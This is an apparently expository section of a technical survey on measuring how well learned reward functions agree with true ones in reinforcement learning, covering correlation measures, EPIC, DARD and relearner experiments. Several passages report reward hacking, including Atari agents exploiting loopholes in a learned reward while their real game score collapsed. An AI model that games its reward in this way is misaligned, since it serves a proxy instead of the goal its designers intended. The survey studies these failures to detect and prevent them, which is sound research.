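*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports all three kinds of agreement for the same learned rewards. Its method, also named LEMUR, trains simulated robots to serve two teachers with different preferences. Each teacher is a script that compares 50-step clips, and LEMUR fits a separate reward model to each teacher's answers. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, one teacher gives most weight to speed and the other to jumping high. The researchers compared LEMUR with PbMORL, which pools the two teachers' answers, and with FPbRL, which gives extra weight to whichever teacher is currently worse off.

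To compare whole behaviours, they ran a population of trained policies and computed Kendall's τ between the true and learned returns. They also computed a version with discounted returns, which they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). The table gives averages over both teachers for Hopper and for a robot arm that closes a drawer.

| Task and method | Pearson, all steps | Pearson, within trajectories | τ, undiscounted returns | TAC, discounted returns |
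|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, LEMUR | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Hopper, PbMORL | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Hopper, FPbRL | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Drawer, LEMUR | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Drawer, PbMORL | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Drawer, FPbRL | 0.35 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.17 |

On Hopper, LEMUR does much better than FPbRL on single steps, but FPbRL orders whole behaviours slightly better. Pearson correlations and τ aren't directly comparable, but converting one to the other makes the contrast greater. For normally distributed values, a Pearson correlation of 0.72 corresponds to a τ of only about 0.51, far below FPbRL's 0.93. Adikari and colleagues suggest that FPbRL orders behaviours consistently even though its reward is badly calibrated at each step. This resembles the case above in which unrelated fluctuations cancel and a shared offset remains.

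On the drawer task, LEMUR's correlation is 0.59 over all steps but 0.34 within trajectories, no better than the other two methods. Its advantage on single steps therefore seems to come from telling trajectories apart, not from following the reward through an episode. Discounting the returns changes FPbRL's coefficient from −0.17 to 0.17, though it varied between training runs by about as much.

The trajectory correlations are coarse. LEMUR's population has six policies, which make only 15 pairs if each contributes one return. Reversing one pair would then change τ by 0.13, which is more than the difference between 0.86 and 0.93 on Hopper. FPbRL's robot made no progress on Hopper despite its high coefficient, but FPbRL also used a different training algorithm, so its reward may not be the cause.

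### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues introduced the coefficient to compare a reward function with a person's preferences, without needing the true reward. The person ranks some trajectories or says which is better in some pairs. The researcher ranks the same trajectories by discounted return under the reward function and compares the two orders with Kendall's tau-b. The coefficient evaluates the discount factor γ along with the reward function, because changing γ can change the ranking even when the reward function stays the same.

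The person can also rank probability distributions over trajectories, which represent risky behaviour. In the earlier example of the car, with a risky policy that crashes one time in ten, the reward function gives this order of expected returns:

1. successful drive (10)
2. risky policy (4)
3. staying parked (0)
4. crash (−50)

Most people would rather stay parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash, so their ranking swaps the middle two. Five of the six pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If the person ranked only the three certain outcomes, the coefficient would be 1 and the error would go unnoticed.

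The same example shows how tau-b treats ties. If the crash has a return of −90, the risky policy has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0 and ties with staying parked. Five pairs are then in the right order, none is reversed, and one is tied only under the reward function:

$$\tau_b=\frac{5-0}{\sqrt{(5+1)(5+0)}}=0.91$$

The tie costs less than a reversal but still costs something. Once the crash return is below −90, the coefficient is 1.

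As with return correlation, shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged only under a condition on start states. Muslimani and colleagues prove that in a task with no final step, shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of two trajectory distributions if and only if they have the same start-state distribution. The average of $\Phi(s_0)$ is then the same for both, so it cancels from the difference between their expected returns. If the start-state distributions differ, some potential reverses the order.

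This condition applies to each pair separately. If every compared pair consists of two trajectories from the door or two from the table, shaping does not affect the coefficient. Shaping can still affect a Pearson correlation that pools both groups, because Pearson's correlation uses the differences between all the returns.

### Does the coefficient help people choose rewards?

Muslimani and colleagues tested this with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. The task was a small grid world where an agent has to find food and water, cannot eat while thirsty, and should spend as little time hungry as possible. The participants saw 12 trajectories ranked by a supposed expert and chose between two reward functions. Each participant did this with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient added, and with both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings.

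| Information shown | Chose the reward that trained better policies | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 |

The improvements in both columns were statistically significant. Participants also took roughly half as long with the coefficient, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The measured times also exclude the time needed to produce the ranking. Three of the 11 participants chose perfectly without help.

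Eleven people is a small sample, and the test favoured the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the same measure of success that the researchers later used to judge the trained policies, so it contained no human mistakes or inconsistencies. The study shows that people choose better when they have a summary of a good ranking, but a real expert's ranking may be worse.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task and used human judgments in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips from Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. Eleven practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward function to fit those preferences. Five saw the return of each trajectory, and the other six saw the coefficient as well.

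Agents trained on the final reward functions from participants who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Participants who saw the coefficient also reported about 30% less workload, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

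### Using the coefficient as a training objective

The obvious next step is to let a computer do the tuning. The coefficient itself is no use for this, because it changes only when a pair switches order, and gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Muslimani and colleagues therefore replace it with an approximation they call Soft-TAC:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[y\,\tanh\!\big(\alpha(\hat G(\tau_1)-\hat G(\tau_2))\big)\Big]$$

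Here $\hat G$ is the learned return, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory and −1 if they prefer the second. A correctly ordered pair adds at most 1, and a reversed pair subtracts at most 1. As α grows, the expression approaches the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of reversed pairs, which is Kendall's τ when there are no ties. The training loss is 1 minus this expression.

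With α = ½, the loss for a pair is exactly twice the Bradley–Terry probability of the trajectory that the person rejected. The usual Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the chosen trajectory. The two losses differ most when the learned reward strongly contradicts a label. If the rejected trajectory has a learned return 10 higher than the chosen one, the logarithmic loss is about 10, and at a difference of 20 it is about 20. The Soft-TAC loss never exceeds 2, so a few wrong labels cannot dominate training. But it is nearly flat when the contradiction is strong, so if the label is right and the reward is badly wrong, gradient descent corrects the reward slowly.

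Muslimani and colleagues prove that with correct labels, the best solutions are exactly the reward functions that put every labelled pair in the right order, if the model can represent at least one of them. They also prove that wrong labels don't change the best solutions if every pair is more likely to be labelled correctly than wrongly. Both proofs take α to infinity, where the loss is flat except where a pair switches order, so they don't strictly cover a training run with finite α.

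In experiments, Soft-TAC matched or beat the logarithmic loss on Lunar Lander, Reacher (a robot arm) and Hopper. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, it produced more distinct driving styles from different preferences. Once the reward has been fitted to maximize the coefficient on the training pairs, a high coefficient on those pairs is no longer independent evidence, so checking the result requires other pairs.

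### One method, several tasks

A method's correlation coefficient can vary greatly from task to task. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) compares five ways of learning a reward from simulated feedback. Its own method, R4, learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". R4 takes one trajectory with each rating, ranks them by learned return, and penalizes the squared difference between rank and rating. If the ranks were exact, this would amount to maximizing Spearman's ρ, much as Soft-TAC maximizes Kendall's τ. PEBBLE, one of the methods compared with R4, learns from pairwise preferences.

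| Simulated robot and task | PEBBLE, TAC | R4, TAC | PEBBLE, true return | R4, true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 0.88 | 0.60 | 464 | 748 |
| Walker, walking | 0.47 | 0.72 | 246 | 737 |
| Humanoid, standing | 0.35 | 0.63 | 30 | 537 |

If there are no ties, PEBBLE's correlation of 0.88 means that 94% of pairs are in the right order, and its correlation of 0.35 means that 68% are. Guessing would give 50%. These results differ too much for a single figure to summarize PEBBLE usefully.

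Part of the gap may come from the trajectories rather than the reward. Kharyal and colleagues computed the coefficient over trajectories encountered during training, and the humanoid trained with PEBBLE almost never stood. Most of its trajectories were probably failures, which are harder to rank than a mixture of failures and successes. Differences in the trajectories may also help explain why R4 has the lower coefficient on the cheetah but trained a much better policy.

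The correlation can vary widely even with the same simulator and learning method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave a language model a detailed description of the true reward for a motorway simulator, had it label preferences, and fitted a reward function to the labels. When the true reward was the average speed of the traffic, the coefficient was 0.97. When it traded speed against safe distances between vehicles, the coefficient was 0.20, with a standard error of 0.20 over three runs. Asking a language model to write the reward function directly from the same descriptions gave 1.00 and 0.17, so the difference seems to come from the true rewards rather than the learning method.

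## How the choice and pooling of trajectories change the correlation

The correlation between a learned and a true reward can be 0.98 on one set of trajectories and 0.45 on another, even if the learned reward's errors are the same size on both. It depends on how much the true returns vary within the set, whether the set mixes trajectories from different environments, and whether it includes the behaviour for which the learned reward is wrong.

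### Range

Suppose the learned return of each trajectory is its true return plus an error that is unrelated to the true return. Let s be the standard deviation of the true returns and e that of the errors. The covariance between true and learned returns is then s², and the learned returns have a variance of s² + e², so

$$\rho=\frac{s^2}{s\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

In the table, e stays at 2 and only the spread of the true returns changes. The last column assumes that returns and errors are normally distributed.

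| Spread of true returns (s) | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.93 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 58% |

A sample that runs from clumsy beginners to experts might have a spread of 10 in true reward, and a sample of near-expert trajectories a spread of 1. The correlation is 0.98 in the first sample and 0.45 in the second, and both figures are correct for their samples. Statisticians call this drop range restriction. A reward with a correlation of 0.98 is good enough to distinguish a robot that breaks dishes from one that doesn't, which is mostly what matters early in training. Towards the end, the choice is between a good policy and a slightly better one, so 0.45 is the relevant figure.

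If the errors have the same spread in both samples, a correlation ρ₁ measured on one sample predicts the correlation ρ₂ on another:

$$\rho_2=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\left(\frac{s_1}{s_2}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\rho_1^2}-1\right)}}$$

If a learned reward's errors have the same spread everywhere, a correlation of 0.9 on a wide sample drops to 0.20 on a sample whose true returns have a tenth of the standard deviation. To reach 0.9 on the narrow sample, the reward would need a correlation of 0.999 on the wide one. The errors could be smaller among near-expert trajectories, though, if most of the training data came from there.

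Automatic evaluation of text has the same problem, because an automatic metric replaces human judgement much as a learned reward replaces the true one. BLEU, for example, scores a translation by the words and phrases it shares with a reference translation. According to *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), BLEU's correlation with human ratings of English–Kazakh translation systems drops from 0.85 to 0.58 without the systems whose human ratings are far from the rest. The drop is smaller in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), which compares a ranking of 75 systems based on human assessments with one based on a language model's. Kendall's τ is 0.89 for all 75 systems and 0.84 without the bottom 15, so the share of pairs that the two rankings order differently rises from about 5.5% to 8%.

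Differences in the range of quality don't fully explain the correlations in these studies. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) keeps only the k summarization systems with the best human scores. On two datasets, the correlations fall as k shrinks and become negative when k is small. The formula can't give a negative value if the errors are unrelated to quality, so either the negative correlations are chance results from few systems, or the metrics' errors are related to quality among the best systems. On another dataset, the correlations for several metrics rise as k shrinks. Likewise, removing the outlying systems raised the correlation for most metrics on Gujarati–English translation.

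### Pooling several environments

Combining trajectories from different environments usually widens the range of reward values. It can also produce a high correlation between two rewards that disagree completely within every environment.

Suppose three trajectories in a kitchen with few dishes have true returns of 1, 2 and 3 and learned returns of 3, 2 and 1. In a kitchen with many dishes, three trajectories have true returns of 11, 12 and 13 and learned returns of 13, 12 and 11. The correlation is −1 in each kitchen, so a robot that maximizes the learned reward picks the worst trajectory in both. But when all six trajectories are pooled, the correlation is 146/154 = 0.95, because both functions give higher returns in the kitchen with more dishes.

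To see how much each part contributes, let B be the share of the variance in true returns that comes from differences between the environments' averages, and $\hat B$ the same share for learned returns. Then

$$\rho_{\text{pooled}}=\sqrt{B\hat B}\;\rho_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}\;\rho_{\text{within}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the environments' averages, and $\rho_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation after subtracting each environment's average from its returns. In the two kitchens, both shares are 0.974, so the pooled correlation is 0.974 × 1 + 0.026 × (−1) = 0.95.

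Rank correlations are less misleading in this example. Spearman's ρ is 0.54 and Kendall's τ is 0.2, and moving the two kitchens' returns farther apart doesn't raise either. With more environments, though, rank correlations can also be misleadingly high. Ten kitchens with ten trajectories each make 4,950 pairs, and 4,500 of them compare trajectories from different kitchens. If the learned reward orders all 4,500 correctly but reverses every pair within a kitchen, τ is still 0.82.

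Pooling can also make a good learned reward look bad. Suppose the true returns are 1, 2 and 3 in the first kitchen and 11, 12 and 13 in the second, while the learned returns are 11, 12 and 13 in the first and 1, 2 and 3 in the second. The correlation is 1 within each kitchen and −0.95 overall. The learned returns in each kitchen are off by a constant, which doesn't change the best policy there, so the error is harmless as long as the robot can't choose which kitchen it works in.

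For training a policy, then, the correlation within environments matters more than the pooled one. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives formulas for two alternatives to pooling, which it uses to compare automatic metrics with human ratings of text that language models wrote to fill gaps in stories. Applied to rewards, with n environments and m policies that each run in all of them, the formulas are

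$$r_{\text{sum}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}C(X_i,Y_i)\qquad\qquad r_{\text{sys}}=C(\bar X,\bar Y)$$

where C is any correlation coefficient, and $X_i$ and $Y_i$ list the m policies' true and learned returns in environment i. The first formula computes a correlation in each environment and averages the results. The second averages each policy's returns over the environments and then computes a single correlation. In the two kitchens, with the same three policies in each, both give −1.

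The correlation within one environment can also differ greatly from the correlation between returns averaged across environments. Suppose each policy has the same true return in every environment, and these returns have a standard deviation of 1 across policies. Suppose also that the learned returns have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 in each environment. The correlation within any one environment is then 0.45. Averaging over 100 environments reduces the errors' standard deviation to 0.2, which raises the correlation to 0.98. The higher figure is the right one for choosing an existing policy to use everywhere, but it would greatly overstate how reliable the learned reward is for training a policy in a single environment.

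For chatbots, each prompt acts as a separate starting state, so pooling replies to different prompts raises the same problem. *Poolwise* (2026) reports that swapping one unrelated prompt for another changes a reply's score about as much as swapping the reply, so a pooled correlation includes a lot of variation unrelated to which reply is best for a given prompt.

The correlation between prompt averages can also mislead. On HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated two replies to each prompt, this correlation is between 0.36 and 0.55 for the six main reward models in *Poolwise* when both averages come from the same two replies. When the model's score comes from one reply and the human rating from the other, the correlation is within 0.08 of zero. The higher correlations therefore reflect agreement about individual replies rather than about which prompts tend to get good ones.

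### Errors outside the sample

A correlation can't reflect the learned reward's errors on behaviour that the sample leaves out, and it reflects errors on rare behaviour only slightly.

Suppose the kitchen robot's learned reward equals the true reward, except that it gives 10 too much for shutting the dish in the oven. The true reward has a standard deviation of 1 across transitions and, to keep the calculation simple, the same average for oven transitions as for the rest. If a share p of the sampled transitions involve the oven, the correlation is

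$$\rho=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+100\,p(1-p)}}$$

The correlation is 0.32 if one transition in ten involves the oven, 0.71 if one in a hundred does, and 0.995 if one in ten thousand does. If only one in 100,000 does, a sample of 10,000 transitions has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the measured correlation is exactly 1. A robot trained on this reward will put every dish in the oven if it finds the bonus.

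Errors in a learned reward outside the sample it was fitted to don't always lead to a worse policy. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes rewards fitted by regression to the true reward on an expert's transitions. After a second goal was added to a small grid world, one such reward gave very different values from the true reward. A policy trained on it still earned almost the same true return as a policy trained on the true reward, in both the old world and the new one. The researchers attribute this partly to luck, and describe another change to the environment that would cause the same kind of reward to produce a true return of 0.

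### The PointMaze experiment

Gleave and colleagues tested how much the choice of sample matters in PointMaze, a simulated maze in which a point has to get around a wall to a goal. They learned four rewards from synthetic data based on the true reward:

- Regression fitted a network to the true reward of individual transitions.
- Preference learning used comparisons of five-step clips.
- Two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) used 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations. In AIRL, one network learns to tell the expert's behaviour from that of a policy, called the generator, while the generator learns to imitate the expert. The first network supplies the reward. One version used only states as input, and the other used states and actions.

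They also designed a fifth reward, Mirage, to defeat their own method. It equals the true reward except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the real goal. This state is far from the start, on the other side of the wall.

The transitions for the comparison came from a policy that acts at random, an expert policy, or a mixture that switches between the two with 5% probability at each step. The researchers also trained nine new policies on each reward, for a million steps each, in the original maze and again in a maze with the wall moved. A policy trained in the original maze runs straight into the moved wall.

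The reported EPIC distances compare rewards after removing potential shaping. The table converts them to correlations with the true reward and also gives the new policies' average true return.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixed | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.999 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
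| Preferences | 0.991 | 0.980 | 0.994 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.67 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −0.20 | −0.73 | −0.60 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.68 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, the two with correlations of at least 0.98 trained good policies in both mazes, while the two AIRL rewards, which had lower correlations, trained bad ones. In the maze with the moved wall, policies trained on the preference reward did better than those trained on the true reward, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. This may be because the preference reward was easier to learn from.

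Gleave and colleagues call their distance robust because the four learned rewards rank in the same order in all three columns and each reward's distance varies by less than a factor of two. The correlations look less stable. The state-only AIRL reward has a correlation of 0.35 with random behaviour and 0.67 with mixed behaviour, and most readers would assume those figures described two different rewards.

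The correlation between whole-episode returns depends even more on the sample. For the preference reward, it is 0.999 with random behaviour but 0.74 with expert behaviour. This is consistent with range restriction, since an expert's episodes are all similar. If the errors were equally large in both samples, the true returns must have varied about 18 times less across the expert's episodes than across the random ones.

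### Mirage and the advice to sample broadly

On random behaviour, Mirage has a higher correlation with the true reward than any of the learned rewards. A random policy rarely reaches the mirage, and the expert almost never does. But policies trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward. The policies trained on Mirage must have found the mirage, because otherwise both groups would have had the same rewards.

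The mixed policy reveals the problem because its expert steps take it around the wall and its random steps then lead it away from the goal, which lowers the correlation to 0.68. The problem would have been harder to detect from the return correlation, which is still 0.94 on the mixed sample.

Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. They consider the expert's behaviour too narrow, and they think very broad distributions waste samples on impossible transitions, such as jumps across the maze. They also tried four deliberately poor distributions. One, called "jail", comes from a random policy that can't leave a small square away from the goal. Another comes from a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal. The last two draw the start and end of each transition independently, either from states that the random policy visited or from a normal distribution.

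| Source of transitions | Regression | Preferences | AIRL, states and actions | Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jail | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 1.000 |
| Policy that goes to the wrong corner | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 1.000 |
| Unrelated states from random behaviour | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.19 | 0.996 |
| Unrelated states from a normal distribution | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 1.000 |

The jail makes the regression reward look worthless, even though that reward trained good policies, and it makes the worst AIRL reward look better. This is probably range restriction at the level of single transitions, where the true reward varies so little inside the square that small errors in the learned reward dominate the correlation.

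Only one of the seven distributions, the mixed policy, showed that Mirage was a bad reward. The normal distribution is broader, covering states all over the maze and beyond, but it gave a correlation of 1.000. Breadth alone is not enough, because the sample needs a reasonable number of transitions in the place where the reward is wrong. Usually nobody knows in advance where that is, but Gleave and colleagues knew because they had put the mirage there themselves. If they had put it at the end of a side passage, the mixed policy might have missed it too.

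The mixed policy also requires an expert. In PointMaze, the expert was a policy trained on the true reward, which is available only in a benchmark. Elsewhere, human demonstrations might serve the same purpose. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including training a policy on it, is predictive only for transitions that occur during the test.

### Rewards that fail a new policy

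The AIRL rewards in PointMaze trained bad policies, but the generators that had learned alongside them were good, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about the same as for policies trained on the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards are reasonable for the transitions the generators make but wrong for those a new policy makes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reward based on states and actions has a correlation of −0.73 even on expert behaviour. Another possible reason is that the reward keeps changing during adversarial training, so the generator learned from the whole series of rewards, while a new policy is trained only on the last one.

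In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues found similar failures with rewards learned from demonstrations and preferences. They took the reward model from their most successful run in each of nine Atari games, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In no game did the new agent do significantly better than the original, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. Its return under the learned reward kept rising while its game score collapsed, because it had found loopholes in the learned reward.

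The researchers also plotted true rewards against learned rewards, summed over 25 steps and over 1,000 steps. For rewards learned from synthetic labels, the two matched reasonably well in most games, including Montezuma's Revenge. But the plots used behaviour from the agent that was trained alongside the learned reward, so they could not show loopholes that only a new agent would find. During the original training, annotators could label a loophole as bad soon after the agent began to exploit it.

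McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied these failures systematically in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They use "sampler" for the policy that is trained alongside the reward and supplies the clips for comparison, and "relearner" for a new policy trained on the finished reward. Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward depends on its forward speed and on how strongly it drives its joints. They trained each reward on 2,000 synthetic comparisons of 50-step clips, collected over 50 rounds.

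The researchers varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each total, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. Longer training gave better samplers but worse relearners. Someone who judged the reward by the sampler's performance would therefore have chosen the wrong setting.

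The mix of clips in the data probably explains this. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range from low to high true reward. With 8 million, the sampler improved quickly, so nearly all the clips showed fast running. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward then overfits to good behaviour and gives poor guidance to an untrained agent. A correlation computed on the sampler's own late trajectories would not reveal this problem, since they also cover only fast running.

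In a small grid world, however, training the sampler for longer did not hurt the relearners, even though the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards began to grow after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues think that a sampler in such a simple world either finds the best policy for the learned reward or fails to explore at all, which makes a gradual decline unlikely.

The design of the reward model also affects how well relearners do. In another grid world, a wall with a narrow gap separates two rooms, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. Samplers mostly stayed there, so the data contained little about the outer room. With a single network as the reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler,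 while the samplers' performance hardly changed.

The single networks sometimes gave unjustified, very high rewards in the outer room, and relearners went there. Averaging five networks helps because they rarely make the same mistake in the same place. If their errors are independent, the average has errors less than half as large. But the networks learn from similar data and may share some mistakes. McKinney and colleagues also warn that remedies from small experiments may not work at a larger scale.

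### Later attempts to prevent the failures

*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem with adversarially learned rewards for simulated walking robots. A new policy trained on these rewards in the same environment ended with a negative return on Ant, a four-legged robot, and stopped improving too early on three others. Older methods of inverse reinforcement learning train the policy to completion after every change to the reward, which tests whether each reward can train a policy by itself. Newer methods save computation by training the policy only a little each time, so they don't test this.

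The researchers made three main changes. They kept all past trajectories in the training data so that the reward model kept training on examples of bad behaviour. They averaged five reward models, each paired with its own policy. They occasionally restarted the policies from scratch during reward learning. With these changes, new policies did much better, though on some robots they needed a lot of training.

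An experiment in *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that slow learning can look like a relearning failure. A point must reach the centre of a plane, and the reward is learned from four demonstrations. The table gives the squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode, so lower is better. Guided cost learning and AIRL are earlier methods. BC-IRL adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it copies the demonstrated actions.

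| Method | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, same starting area | New policy, new starting area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Guided cost learning produced a perfect policy, but its reward could not train a new one, even from the same starting area. The AIRL reward trained a new policy well from that area. From new starting points it did worse after 5 million steps, but the distance fell to 0.08 after 15 million. The AIRL reward was high along the demonstrated paths, which all lead to the goal, and low everywhere else. A policy that started elsewhere had little to guide it but eventually found the goal. The reward was therefore hard to learn from but had roughly the right optimum. More training would not have helped with Mirage, because its optimum is in the wrong place.

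More training can even make a policy worse. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a flawed hand-written reward and learn a correction to it. In each round they train a policy on the current reward and collect preferences between its trajectories and those of a reference policy. To check for relearning failures, they trained new policies on the repaired rewards in simulators of traffic, insulin dosing and a pandemic. The new policies performed close to optimally in all three. Training for more steps than the repair used improved the pandemic policy further, but training for substantially more made the insulin policy worse. They therefore advise training a new policy for about as many steps as the repair used.

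Their method worked about equally well when the reference policy was an untrained network. They conclude that the reference policy doesn't need to perform well, as long as it covers states and actions that are useful to compare with the trained policy's.

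## Distances that depend on the environment's dynamics

EPIC also requires rewards for transitions that cannot occur in the environment. To remove shaping, it averages each reward function over moves from a state to random other states, whether or not the dynamics allow those moves. For a kitchen robot, most of these moves would cross the room in a single time step.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward function gives arbitrary values to impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting, because nothing like them occurs in the training data. These values affect the averages used to canonicalize the reward for every transition, including possible ones. Wulfe and colleagues therefore compare rewards under the dynamics of one environment.

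Impossible transitions are worth including, though, because a move that is impossible in one kitchen may be possible in another, where a second door leads straight from the hall to the sink. EPIC's regret bound applies under any dynamics if the coverage is broad enough, and it could not if the distance left out transitions that only some environments allow. Wulfe and colleagues accept that, without knowledge of the dynamics, it is reasonable to treat two rewards as different when they disagree only about impossible transitions. But they argue that the physics of a robot's surroundings often changes little between training and use, and that in such cases including impossible moves like teleportation gains little and makes the measured distance unreliable.

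### How DARD removes shaping

Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), requires a model T of the dynamics. The canonical form becomes

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here A is a random action, S′ is a state that can follow s under T, and S″ is a state that can follow s′ under T. In EPIC, the random next states come from a single distribution over all states, regardless of where the robot is. The remaining steps are the same in both methods.

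Potential shaping terms still cancel, because the potentials of s, s′, S′ and S″ each appear with a plus sign and a minus sign. This holds for any transition model T, even a wrong one, so errors in the model can't make two rewards look different if they differ only by shaping.

Suppose a robot in a 100-metre corridor moves at most one metre per step. EPIC uses rewards for jumps of any length up to the whole corridor. DARD's last term also includes some impossible moves, because S″ follows s′ rather than S′, but none is longer than three metres. Wulfe and colleagues expect a learned reward to be fairly accurate for moves this close to possible ones.

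### Bouncing Balls and Reacher

They tested the method on two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers towards a goal while avoiding moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. They compared five rewards with the true one:

- a shaped copy of the true reward;
- the same shaped reward, but with random noise for impossible transitions;
- a network fitted by regression to the shaped reward on real transitions;
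- a network fitted in the same way, but on transitions that pair a state with an unrelated next state;
- a network fitted to synthetic preferences.

The table shows each reward's distance from the true reward, computed on a sample from random behaviour, and the average true return of policies trained on that reward.

| Reward | Balls, EPIC | Balls, DARD | Balls, return | Reacher, EPIC | Reacher, DARD | Reacher, return |
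|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, noise if impossible | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression, real transitions | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Regression, unrelated states | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

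In Bouncing Balls, policies trained on the ordinary regression reward were as good as those trained on the shaped reward. The regression reward's DARD distance of 0.028 corresponds to a correlation of 0.998, but its EPIC distance of 0.690 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.05. Without removing shaping, the distance would have been 0.642, slightly better than EPIC's.

The network trained on pairs of unrelated states has an EPIC distance of only 0.014, which supports the explanation that impossible transitions cause the problem. Training on such pairs isn't a practical solution, however. The true reward here is a program that returns a number for any pair of states, but a person can't sensibly rate a transition in which a robot teleports.

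The size of EPIC's error in Bouncing Balls is partly due to the researchers' choice of inputs. They gave the networks the squared distances between the balls' successive positions, which become very large when the balls teleport. In Reacher, where the networks received the plain states and actions, the regression reward's EPIC distance is 0.182, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.93.

The Reacher result matters more for choosing a reward. EPIC places the preference reward closer to the true one than the regression reward, although policies trained on the preference reward had a return of 32.8, compared with 82.3 for the regression reward. The two EPIC distances differ by only about 1.5 standard errors, so it seems more likely that EPIC failed to tell the rewards apart than that it reliably reversed them. DARD puts them in the right order, with a gap of nearly five standard errors. But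 its distances correspond to correlations of 0.995 and 0.992, which give no indication that one reward trains far worse policies.

Wulfe and colleagues also generated 128 rewards for Reacher with random weights on the distance to the target, the size of the actions and a bonus for reaching the target. Rewards with a smaller DARD distance generally trained better policies. This was largely because of the sign of the bonus, since a negative bonus trains the arm to stay away from the target. Some rewards had a small DARD distance but led to low returns because they consisted almost entirely of the bonus, which made them slow to learn from.

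### Errors in the model of the dynamics

When the researchers replaced the simulators with neural networks trained to predict the next state, most DARD distances hardly changed. The main exception was Reacher with expert behaviour, where the regression reward's distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143. The network predicted movements that were too large, which carried the arm clearly out of the goal area, where rewards are easier to predict than at the edge. This made the learned reward look more accurate than it was.

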